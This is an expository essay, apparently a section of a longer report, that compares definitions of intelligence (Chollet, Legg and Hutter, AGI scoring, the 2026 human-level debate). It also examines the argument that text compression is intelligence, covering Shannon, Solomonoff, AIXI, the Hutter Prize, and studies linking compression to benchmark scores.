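Chollet agrees that intelligence involves adapting to a range of problems, but argues that skill is poor evidence of it because developers can produce skill by writing the solution into a program or by supplying enough training data to cover nearly every situation the program will meet. His extreme example is a program that stores a huge number of video-game situations, each with a suitable action, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With enough data it could play any video game well, but it would have almost no ability to generalise.

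Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that also work on other things. A machine may have reached the same level by a method that is useless for anything else.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and what it has been through. Leaving out some weights and averages, each task contributes

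skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet measures priors, experience and generalisation difficulty as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the part of the solution the system starts with. Experience is the relevant information that the system receives during training and did not already have. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that still has to be worked out, given the original system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

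Suppose two systems each start with priors of 0.2 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The first needs 0.3 of experience, so the task contributes 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1 to its intelligence score. The second needs 0.8, so the task contributes 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. The task would add almost nothing to the score of a system with the whole solution built in, because that system would have no generalisation left to do.

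Chollet's formula also conflicts with the idea that compression is intelligence. The shortest program that handles past situations perfectly may lack information it needs for future ones. Suppose a program has to label points on a line, and its training examples are −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". A very short program could label only the points above zero "true". It would get −0.1 wrong if the correct label were "true", while a longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one would get it right.

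One example can't establish that longer programs generally predict better. Chollet's argument is also about compressing behaviour, which can discard information, whereas lossless compression of a text keeps all of it. So his argument counts against always choosing the shortest rule that fits, but not directly against using code length to measure how well a model predicts.

It matters which part of an AI system we measure. Chollet thinks the process that learns can be intelligent, but a finished network that no longer learns is only a product of that process. On this view, a finished language model's loss measures its skill. The amount of data it took to reach that loss would be closer to what he means by intelligence.

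Chollet measures efficiency in terms of information, not computing power, but other researchers include limited resources in their definitions. Pei Wang, for example, defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter object that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller. But their measure favours fast learners, because they start earning reward sooner, so their view of learning from data is closer to Chollet's than it appears from the two formulas.

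They disagree more about whose tasks count. Legg and Hutter want a scale that isn't specific to humans. Chollet thinks any measure of intelligence needs a chosen range of tasks, and that the human range is the only one we can now assess meaningfully. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Scores for running, swimming and sit-ups would probably correlate, but a very fit person still couldn't survive on Venus. Human thinking is specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but much worse at finding the longest one.

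Chollet's formula also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it exactly. He offered it as a guide for building tests and built one himself, called ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles meant to require only basic knowledge of objects, goals, numbers and shapes. He doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique written as a dialogue, also accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word.

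### Scoring AI on human abilities

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with abilities as broad as a person's, though definitions vary. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have debated AGI largely without reference to research on human intelligence tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and it takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence.

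Ten abilities each count for 10% of the total. Testers break each one into narrower abilities, such as recalling a story or spotting what is wrong with a picture, and check whether the AI can do tasks of that kind. The questions are not fixed, so testers can use the best material available at the time. The tasks leave out physical skills and economically valuable expertise.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
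|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have outperformed it, so its overall 2025 score of 57% is not an estimate of current AI capability.

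A total like this can hide a complete failure in one area. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate performance across all the abilities, and compares ways of combining the scores. A geometric mean, for instance, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would reduce its overall result to zero.

A list of human abilities also may not suit a machine, because the list comes from correlations among people's scores and a machine's abilities might group differently. Legg and Hutter raised a related worry in 2007 about an earlier proposal to give AI systems human intelligence tests. Using such tests means assuming that the test-taker is not a bundle of special-purpose programs for answering test questions, which an AI system could be. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by testing many narrow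 abilities, but a large enough bundle of programs could still pass.

### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, tries to choose among the existing definitions by a common standard, borrowed from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that a scientific definition of a vague everyday word can't be right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory. Such a definition should be similar to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for science, and simple. For example, defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but very different from ordinary usage.

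Joseph Chen applies the four criteria to six candidates: IQ scores, complex problem-solving, earning reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, and predicting. He finds that prediction explains a lot and is practical to test, but that it leaves out how predictions lead to action. For example, a passenger who correctly predicts that a ferry will sink but boards it anyway doesn't benefit from the prediction. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability both to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions.

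The second part requires someone to decide what counts as a benefit, a problem that a pure measure of prediction avoids. For an animal the benefit might be survival, but there is no obvious answer for a language model that only continues text.

*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) also treats prediction as one part of intelligence, which it defines as the capacity of a system with limited resources to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves its prediction, control and robustness. A huge table of random numbers contains plenty of information but isn't intelligent by this definition, because none of that information helps the system do anything.

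Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, starts from analogy instead, and defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more of them. Given a horse as an example of transport, an intelligent system might come up with a car. Ng measures this ability with a family of "distinguishers", which can be human judges or programs, that score each item between 0 and 1. The measure is the largest gap that any distinguisher finds between the score for the original items and the score for the new ones.

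Suppose three judges rate how much some drawings look like the work of a particular studio. Their average ratings are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 for the genuine drawings, and 0.85, 0.84 and 0.70 for an AI system's drawings. The gaps are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.10, so the system is intelligent about this concept to within a tolerance of 0.10, but not to within 0.05.

Ng's definition does not require a system to learn. He accepts that a language model with fixed parameters can be intelligent in a given area, as can a system that relies on memorised answers. He treats the speed of learning, which Chollet emphasises, as a separate dimension. He also counts a species producing offspring as an expression of intelligence. Under the formula, even a photocopier that reproduced the studio's drawings perfectly would qualify as intelligent, because its gap would be zero for every judge.

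One objection is that this merely gives the word a new meaning. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), which proposes another measure based on Kolmogorov complexity, responds to the same objection by pointing out that there is no agreed "real" intelligence for a definition to miss. But a lack of agreement doesn't make every definition equally good. Carnap's requirement that a definition be similar to ordinary usage rules out the 100-metre race and also counts against the photocopier.

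*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view to Ng. Richardson and colleagues hold that intelligence consists in the process of attempting something, failing and revising the attempt, so two systems can give identical answers without being equally intelligent. They propose seven measurable features of this process for comparing people with machines. Current AI agents have some of these features and only appear to have others, and no current agent frames its own problems. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, say they don't care what goes on inside an agent, even if the agent is a gigantic table of stored answers.

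### The dispute over current AI

These differences became public in February 2026, when *Nature* published a comment by four researchers in philosophy, computer science and linguistics. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. They assume that humans have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody has it (quoted in the online notes *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, 2026).

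An article by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes the three levels of evidence they consider. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, enough to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. Above that is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem-solving in several subjects. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because few humans achieve it. They judged that leading language models had already reached the first two. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist.

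We judge people by this kind of evidence, but whether we can judge machines by it depends on Chollet's point about chess. If an olympiad medal is evidence of general intelligence only because of how humans come to win one, then a machine's medal is weaker evidence of it. Supporters of the comment can answer that success across many unrelated subjects is much harder to achieve without general intelligence than success at one game.

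The comment also treats many features of human thinking as inessential. Hendrycks and colleagues give a tenth of their score to storing new long-term memories. Someone with severe amnesia can't store such memories but may still reason and converse well, and most of us would hesitate to say they lack general intelligence.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply published the same month, complains that the comment moves from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though they meant the same thing, but its main objection is to the question itself. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because building it would require us to model systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. Even if that is true of the human mind, it rules out AGI only if a machine has to work like a human mind, and these definitions differ on whether it does.

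More evidence about what AI can do may not settle the disagreement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares "general intelligence" with what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. These are terms from politics, art and morality, such as "democracy", that competent speakers argue over endlessly because people use them to praise as well as to describe. "Intelligence" meets several of Gallie's conditions. It is a term of approval for something with many parts, and rival groups use it knowing that others disagree. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether it meets all the conditions, in particular that the rivals recognise a shared example of what they are arguing about.

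He then takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks it against several kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance, and failed under those based on human ability tests or learning efficiency. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He chose the definitions and scored the claim himself, so others might get different results, but the exercise illustrates how people can agree on the facts about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

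Researchers might also disagree because the word "intelligence" is ambiguous. Carnap found that people who argued about "probability" were using one word for two things, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run. Both concepts were useful once they had separate names. Researchers could separate "task performance" from "learning efficiency" in the same way, and measure each without deciding which one to call intelligence. This might not end the argument, however. Aguilera Briones argues that company valuations, regulation and public research budgets can depend on who gets to say that AGI has arrived, so people have an interest in keeping the word.

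*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976 that intelligence is "a meaningless concept in and of itself". If he was right, an intelligence score is meaningless until someone specifies the tasks and circumstances it covers.

### Where prediction fits

Certainty alone does not make a system intelligent under any of these definitions, so predictive entropy has no separate role in them. Cross-entropy loss is more relevant because it measures how well a model predicts what actually comes next, though how much a low loss matters depends on the definition.

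| Definition | Role of a prediction measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C-Test | The thing itself | The score comes from supplying missing letters in sequences, though it counts right answers and not bits. |
| Ng | Nearly the thing itself, for one kind of text | A model whose probabilities matched the true ones could generate text that no judge could tell from the original. |
| Joseph Chen | Component | Intelligence also includes benefiting from the predictions. |
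| *Intelligence as Useful Structure* | Component | Control and robustness count as well. |
| Legg and Hutter | Component | Some environments give reward for correct predictions, but many others require action. |
| Chollet | Evidence | Loss measures skill, so it has to be set against the system's priors and experience. |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Evidence | Good prediction may go along with knowledge and writing ability, but it is not one of the ten scores. |
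| Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues | Indirect evidence | They rely on conversation and expert problem-solving. |
| Richardson and colleagues | Weak evidence | Loss scores a model's predictions and leaves out how it attempts and revises a solution. |

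## Why would better prediction or compression amount to intelligence?

Most of these definitions give prediction some role in intelligence, but people who say that compression is intelligence claim more. They argue that anything that can predict a text can also compress it. The best possible predictor considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives the most weight to short ones. Once a goal is added, its predictions are enough to determine the best possible actions. They conclude that a program that compresses better is closer to an ideal agent, and so more intelligent.

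Mathematicians have proved versions of every step in this argument except the last, which goes from an ideal that no computer can run to the models people build.

### Guessing the next letter

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon asked how much information a letter of English carries. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.70 bits. Accounting for letter frequencies lowers the figure to 4.14, and accounting for groups of three letters lowers it to about 3.3. Shannon had no tables for longer groups, so he turned to people, because speakers of a language know a great deal about its patterns without being able to list them.

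In one of Shannon's experiments, a person guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time and was told the right answer after each miss. The guesser got 89 of 129 characters right and made most of the errors at the beginnings of words and syllables. Shannon then wrote out the passage with a dash in place of every correct guess. An identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses, could restore the original from this version. Prediction is therefore a kind of compression, in which the twin corresponds to the decoder's copy of the model.

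Shannon also had people keep guessing each character until they were right, and counted the guesses. With 100 characters of context, the first guess was right 80% of the time. These counts set upper and lower limits on the entropy of English. For example, suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time, the second 10% and the third 10%. The text can be recovered from the guess counts, so its entropy can't be higher than theirs, which is 0.92 bits per character. The lowest entropy that fits the same results is 0.3 × log₂ 3, or 0.48 bits per character. This occurs when the next character is certain 70% of the time and is otherwise one of three equally likely options.

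Shannon's data put the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, though he warned that his samples were small. The lower limit strictly holds only for a perfect guesser, but he thought this made little difference in practice.

### The shortest explanation

In 1964, Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every computer program whose output begins with the data so far. It gives each n-bit program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ and, for each possible next symbol, adds up the weights of the programs that output that symbol next.

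Suppose the data are 01010101 and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 15 bits long and prints 01 four times, then only ones. The shorter program has 32 times the weight, so the predictor gives a 97% probability that the next digit is 0. If the next digit is 1, the shorter program no longer fits the data, and the predictor uses only the longer one.

Solomonoff's method comes with a strong guarantee, which is easiest to see in a version where the programs output probabilities. Let μ be the true source of the data, and k the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. That program is one of those the predictor M is averaging, with a weight of 2⁻ᵏ. So for any text x,

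M(x) ≥ 2⁻ᵏ μ(x), which means that −log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + k

However long the text is, the predictor's total surprisal is at most k bits more than that of someone who knew the true source from the beginning. If k is 1,000, the extra surprisal over a million symbols averages at most 0.001 bits per symbol. The same inequality gives the limit on the number of mistakes the predictor makes on binary data generated by a fixed rule, because each wrong guess adds at least one bit of surprisal.

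The ideal predictor is also an ideal compressor. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. That program alone adds about 2^−K(x) to the probability the predictor assigns to x, so the predictor's surprisal for x is at most about K(x) bits. Arithmetic coding could then store x in about that many bits. But no computer can run this predictor exactly, for the same reason that no computer can calculate K.

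Gregory Chaitin, another founder of the theory of program length, summed up its lesson for science as "comprehension is compression". A scientific theory is like a program that calculates the observations. If the theory is as long as the observations, it explains nothing, because a theory of that length exists for any data. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, give the example of Newton's mechanics, which compressed a huge number of observations of the planets into a few laws but needed corrections for anomalies such as Mercury's orbit. They add that a useful theory must also give its predictions faster than the events unfold.

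### Adding a choice of action

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, combines Solomonoff's predictor with a goal. The agent considers every program that could be running its environment, given all its past actions, observations and rewards. It then scores each plan:

score of a plan = Σ 2^(−length of q) × (total future reward from the plan if program q is running the environment), with the sum taken over every program q that fits the past

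A plan can include different responses to different future observations. AIXI takes the first action of the plan with the highest score, observes the result, discards the programs that predicted it incorrectly, and scores the plans again.

Suppose two programs remain, with lengths of 10 and 12 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, or 80% and 20%. Waiting would earn a reward of 1 under either program. Opening a door would earn 1.2 under the shorter program and nothing under the longer one. The weighted average for opening the door is 0.96, so AIXI waits.

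Popular accounts often simplify this. A post on the technology site Slashdot describes the best move as finding the smallest program that predicts the observations and assuming that program controls the environment. In the example, such an agent would open the door. Bowery (2006), in *Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence*, quotes a claim that Hutter proved optimal behaviour to be equivalent to compressing observations. This claim is too strong because compression provides only AIXI's forecasts, while the rewards and the search through possible plans are separate parts of the design.

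### Text as a test of intelligence

Nobody can run AIXI, so using the argument requires a practical test. *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahoney, 1999) suggested compressing ordinary text. Answering a Turing test question such as "What are roses?" seems to take the same knowledge of the world as completing the sentence "Roses are ___".

In a later essay, *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney argues that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test. A perfect compressor would assign the right probability to every possible text, including every possible conversation. It could therefore give each reply as often as people would, and the judge could not tell it from a person.

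Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this idea in a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. In his example, a model has read a detective novel up to the point where the detective is about to name the culprit. To predict the name well, the model would need to have followed the plot and the clues. People and events produce text, so a model has to learn about them to predict text really well.

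A model might also use shortcuts to name the culprit. It could pick the least likely suspect, because novelists often do, or recall a review that gave away the ending. Sutskever's supporters can answer that such shortcuts work only some of the time, so a model that followed the clues would have a lower loss over enough novels. That would still leave open whether the model understood the novels.

### The Hutter Prize

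Hutter launched a prize in 2006 to encourage better text compression as a route to artificial general intelligence. The Hutter Prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, gives the reason: "While intelligence is a slippery concept, file sizes are hard numbers." Contestants at first compressed 100 million bytes of English Wikipedia. Since 2020 they have had to compress a file of a billion bytes called enwik9, using less than 10 gigabytes of memory and about 50 hours of computing. If the old record is L bytes and the new one S, the winner receives

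€500,000 × (L − S)/L

An entry must beat the record by at least 1%.

In 2007 *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold*, written under the name Baldrson, announced that a new record of 1.319 bits per character was almost at the "threshold for artificial intelligence", meaning the top of Shannon's range. Later winners passed this threshold, reaching 1.278 in 2009 and 1.225 in 2017, but their programs were still file compressors. The comparison was poor from the start because Shannon's texts contained only letters and spaces, while the Wikipedia file also has capitals, punctuation and formatting code, some of it very repetitive. Shannon's 1.3 bits is also an upper limit on the entropy of English, so there is no reason to think that intelligence begins there.

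Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the current prize record in September 2024. Their program, fx2-cmix, compressed enwik9 to 110,793,128 bytes and won them €7,950. A newer submission, *cmix-obias*, builds on it.

The total includes the decompression program, so an entrant can't win by storing a copy of Wikipedia inside it. This also rules out ordinary large language models, whose parameters take up far more space than the file. Tsai (2026) used language models without further training and compressed enwik9 to about 18% of its original size, including the model.

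*tufazip* (He, 2026) uses a fairly large model without storing most of it. The program comes with a small trained model of 4.33 megabytes and copies parts of it to build one with 163 million parameters, which continues to learn as it compresses the file. The decoder repeats the same learning on the text it has already recovered, so the compressed file doesn't have to contain the final parameters. Its total of 105,388,353 bytes ranked second on Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark in September 2026. The benchmark is separate from the prize, which has stricter limits on computing.

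| Method | Size of enwik9 after compression, with any model included |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters (Delétang and colleagues) | 1,408.9% |
| gzip | 32.3% |
| Language model without further training (Tsai) | about 18% |
| fx2-cmix | 11.1% |
| tufazip | 10.5% |

The tufazip result is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than an ordinary loss figure is. The model predicts each part of the file using only its small initial training and what it has learned from earlier parts, so a model that learns faster produces a shorter file.

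But enwik9 is only one file, and the Hutter Prize rules allow entrants to tune a program to it even if the program fails on everything else. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, suspects that some recent entries fit the file too closely, and asks whether the programs are learning syntax, meaning or just formatting. Every special rule adds to the size of the decompression program, so it only helps if it saves more space than it takes up. That prevents cheating, but a rule about Wikipedia's formatting could save enough space without making the program any better at anything else.

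### Whether good compressors are also good predictors

Arithmetic coding turns a good predictor into a good compressor. The argument from compression to intelligence also requires the reverse, because otherwise a program might compress well without predicting well.

In 2023 Delétang and colleagues tested both directions. One of the models they used was Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that Google DeepMind had trained mainly on text. It compressed small pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%, not counting the size of the model itself. PNG, a format designed for images, reached 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, reached 30.3%. This suggests that training on text can teach a model to pick up patterns in very different data.

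They also used ordinary compressors such as gzip to generate text. Each possible next token got a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of bits it would add to the compressed file. The generated text was poor.

Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) explain part of the problem in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*. Code lengths are whole numbers of bits, so this method can only give tokens weights in ratios such as 1 to 1, 2 to 1 or 4 to 1. Suppose the true probabilities of two tokens are 0.6 and 0.4. The closest available match is ⅔ and ⅓, which adds an average of 0.014 bits per token. The method makes the same error every time, so it adds about 14 bits over 1,000 tokens.

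Mazor and colleagues avoid this by working with complete texts. They prove that next-token prediction is equivalent to monotone compression, in which the codes keep the alphabetical order of the texts. Arithmetic coding has this property. An efficient predictor whose expected total loss is within δ bits of the best possible yields an efficient monotone compressor whose average code length is within δ + 2 bits of the best possible. Conversely, a monotone compressor within δ bits of the best possible yields a predictor within δ bits of the best possible.

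The second construction feeds random bits to the decoder. Suppose the codes for three texts are 0, 10 and 11. Half of all random strings begin with 0, so the decoder outputs the first text half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. In general, a text with an n-bit code comes up with a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ. To find the probability of a particular next token, the predictor needs the combined probability of all the texts that begin with the text so far followed by that token. Because the code preserves order, the random strings that produce those texts form a single block. The predictor can find the two ends of the block by repeatedly halving the range, without going through the texts one by one.

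For compressors in general, the equivalence depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a familiar candidate. Much of modern cryptography relies on such functions. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most cryptographers believe they do.

If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, some data are easy to compress but hard to predict. For example, a text might consist of 3,000 random-looking binary digits followed by the 1,000-digit seed from which a program calculated them. A compressor that reads the whole text can keep only the seed, so it needs 1,000 bits. An efficient predictor that reads from the beginning can't tell the first 3,000 digits from coin tosses, so it loses about one bit on each. Mazor and colleagues prove that in cases of this kind, every efficient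 predictor's extra loss grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. If one-way functions don't exist, any efficient compressor can be turned into a good predictor with only a small error.

So a low compression score is not always evidence of good prediction. The result doesn't affect comparisons between language models, because they are already predictors. It also concerns only loss and code length, so linking either to intelligence requires a separate argument.

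### Solving puzzles by compressing them

Liao and Gu (2025) tested that link more directly in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*. They built CompressARC, which tries to solve Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles by compressing them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to one more grid.

Suppose we want the shortest program that prints all the grids in a puzzle, with any output allowed in place of the missing answer. A program that stores every coloured square separately would be long. One that contains the hidden rule can be much shorter, and the answer it prints will probably follow the rule too.

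Searching through all possible programs would take far too long, so CompressARC uses a small neural network with 76,000 parameters. The network turns random numbers z into a probability for each colour in each square. For every puzzle it starts from scratch and adjusts its parameters, together with the distribution of z, to reduce

(bits needed to specify z) + (surprisal of the grids it can see)

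This sum doesn't include the missing answer, so the network can fill it in. CompressARC gives its two best answers after 2,000 rounds of adjustment, which take about 20 minutes.

In one puzzle, a grid is divided into boxes and the colour of each box depends on its position. After 50 rounds, the network had copied the dividing lines into its answer. By 200 rounds it was filling the spaces between them with blobs of colour, and by 350 it had the right colours on the right sides. Liao and Gu found that, at the end, z stored the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would describe the rule.

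CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, while a standard type of neural network trained only on each puzzle's visible examples solved 0.75%. Other methods have scored higher. A program that tried large numbers of rules got 40%, though on a different set of puzzles, and OpenAI's o3 model had already reached 87.5% in 2024 after training on data from the internet.

The 20% is impressive for a system that wasn't trained on any other puzzle, but compression doesn't explain all of it. Liao and Gu designed the network so that rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours makes no difference, and gave it operations suited to grids. They used the training puzzles to improve this design. In Chollet's terms, the system had little experience but strong priors. Liao and Gu also treat the length of the network's parameters as fixed in the sum the system minimises, so that sum only roughly approximates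 the length of a program.

### What the theorems leave out

Solomonoff's guarantee applies to a predictor that considers every possible program. Real models have a fixed design, and their limited training can end in a mediocre solution. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the link between compression and intelligence may hold only under ideal conditions, such as unlimited data and perfect training.

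The guarantee can also be very weak. Nobody knows how long a program would have to be to capture the true probabilities of English text. If the shortest such program is a billion bits long, the guarantee allows the ideal predictor a billion bits of extra surprisal, more than tufazip uses to store all of enwik9.

Defenders can reply that the ideal shows what to aim for, and that the link between prediction and code length holds exactly for real models too. Chinchilla's results on images and CompressARC's on puzzles are evidence that ordinary, finite systems also benefit from looking for shorter descriptions. But neither result shows that every reduction in loss makes a model more capable. Researchers have to test that by comparing real models' losses with their capabilities.

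Joseph Chen pointed out that prediction also leaves out the choice of action. Even an agent with a clear goal has to search for a plan that achieves it. With only 10 possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 actions, so the search would be enormous even if the agent could perfectly predict where each sequence leads.

The usual reply is that text is full of records of people making decisions. A model that can predict a chess master's next move can also play that move, and post-training can then give the model a goal. Prediction is therefore a good basis for action, but training on prediction alone doesn't reward a model for doing better than the people it learned from. If most players would make a certain mistake in a position, the model scores best by predicting that mistake.

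### Statistical and algorithmic patterns

Programs such as gzip compress data by finding repeated strings. They can't compress the binary digits of π, which show no such repetition, although a short program can calculate as many of them as anyone wants. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue that intelligence depends on finding patterns like the rule that generates π, which they call algorithmic, and that language models mostly find statistical patterns, such as repeated strings.

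In the SuperARC test, language models had to write formulas that reproduced 100 short binary sequences. A correct formula earned full credit only if it expressed some rule. One that listed the positions of the 1s earned a tenth of the credit, and one that just printed the sequence earned a hundredth. The score also depended on how much the formula compressed the sequence. The best language model, ChatGPT-4.5, scored 0.042 out of 1, entirely from listing positions. Several newer models, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored zero because all their formulas were wrong.

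These scores are hard to interpret. The researchers' own method, which estimates complexity by running huge numbers of small programs, scores a perfect 1 by design. The shortest way to reproduce a short, irregular sequence may also be to print it, in which case the test penalises the right answer. The models did much better on sequences of whole numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to the models remembering well-known sequences, and leave them out of the main score.

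The distinction matters even if the test is flawed, because a low loss on ordinary text might come mostly from statistical patterns. Someone who thinks prediction is enough can answer that text also contains algorithmic patterns. To predict what follows "347 + 585 =" reliably, a model has to be able to add, unless it has memorised the answer. Using either kind of pattern lowers a model's cross-entropy loss. However, sums and program outputs make up a small part of most text, so a model could get many of them wrong and still have a low loss.

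### Bits that matter more than others

Loss weights every bit equally, although some words matter far more than others. Suppose a 1,000-token answer to a medical question contains one decisive token, the name of the right drug, and a better model raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.9. This saves log₂(0.9/0.1), or about 3.17 bits, which averages to about 0.003 bits per token over the whole answer.

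Another model could reach the same loss by making every token in the answer about 0.2% more probable, for example by raising a probability of 0.5 to 0.501. It would be slightly better at predicting commas and common phrases but would still get the drug wrong most of the time.

Sutskever's detective novel example has the same problem. If there are six suspects, a model that gives each the same probability has a loss of 2.58 bits on the culprit's name, while a model that gives the culprit a 90% probability has a loss of 0.15 bits. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, this improvement lowers the average loss by about 0.00002 bits per token.

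Defenders of prediction have a good answer when it comes to training. Models train on trillions of tokens, and decisive words recur in different forms. Once a model has learned grammar and common phrases, it can improve further mainly by learning harder things, such as facts and reasoning. Saving 3.17 bits on one token is also a large gain, and training pushes the model towards it however many easy tokens surround it.

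This explains how training on prediction could produce a capable model, but a small difference in average loss is still hard to interpret. Researchers can address that by measuring loss only on the tokens that matter, such as the name of the drug. But someone has to choose those tokens, so the result depends on that person's judgment as well as on the number of bits.

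## Do models that compress text better score higher on tests?

In the best-known comparison, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how well 31 base models compress text, ran them on 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and found a correlation of −0.93 between bits per character and average score. The correlation is negative because a better compressor needs fewer bits. In research on human intelligence, the correlation between a single measure of reaction time and intelligence test scores is rarely much stronger than −0.5. Later studies also found that loss often predicts test scores, but not on many tasks.

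### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

Huang and colleagues covered three areas and collected fresh text for each.

| Area | Text to compress | Benchmarks | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages, 131 million characters | 5 | 19 | −0.94 |
| Coding | Python code from GitHub, 98 million characters | 3 | 28 | −0.94 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers, 101 million characters | 4 | 19 | −0.95 |

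The text dated from June to October 2023, the newest available, so the models were unlikely to have seen it in training. The 1,900-token context window moved forward 512 tokens at a time so that most tokens had plenty of text before them.

Nineteen of the 31 models were general-purpose, from series such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The other twelve specialised in code or mathematics and were tested only in their own area, so the overall figure of −0.93 comes from the 19 general-purpose models. A straight line predicted those models' average scores with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. In mathematics, each reduction of 0.01 bits per character went with a score about 2.5 points higher, based on the results in the paper's appendix. Mixtral and Jamba, which have unusual designs, fell close to the same line as the rest.

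Part of the correlation might come from how the benchmarks are scored. On four of the twelve, the software calculates the perplexity of each answer option and counts the option with the lowest as the model's choice, so the test score and the compression score both come from the probabilities a model gives to text. But the correlation was just as strong (−0.95) on TriviaQA, a quiz on which models have to write their answers.

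### What the headline figure leaves out

In this study, "intelligence" means the average benchmark score, so the result is about test scores and doesn't establish what those scores measure.

The correlation also depends on which text the models compress. Huang and colleagues found that it was only −0.62 between mathematics scores and compression of web pages, and −0.83 between knowledge scores and compression of Python code. In another test, models had to solve school mathematics problems by writing programs. Their scores correlated at −0.73 with compression of Python code and −0.79 with compression of mathematics papers, but at −0.93 with compression of the two combined. No single compression score therefore predicts everything, and researchers have to choose text that resembles the test. Trying many collections of text and keeping the one with the strongest correlation would exaggerate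 the link. Huang and colleagues say they chose theirs by simple rules.

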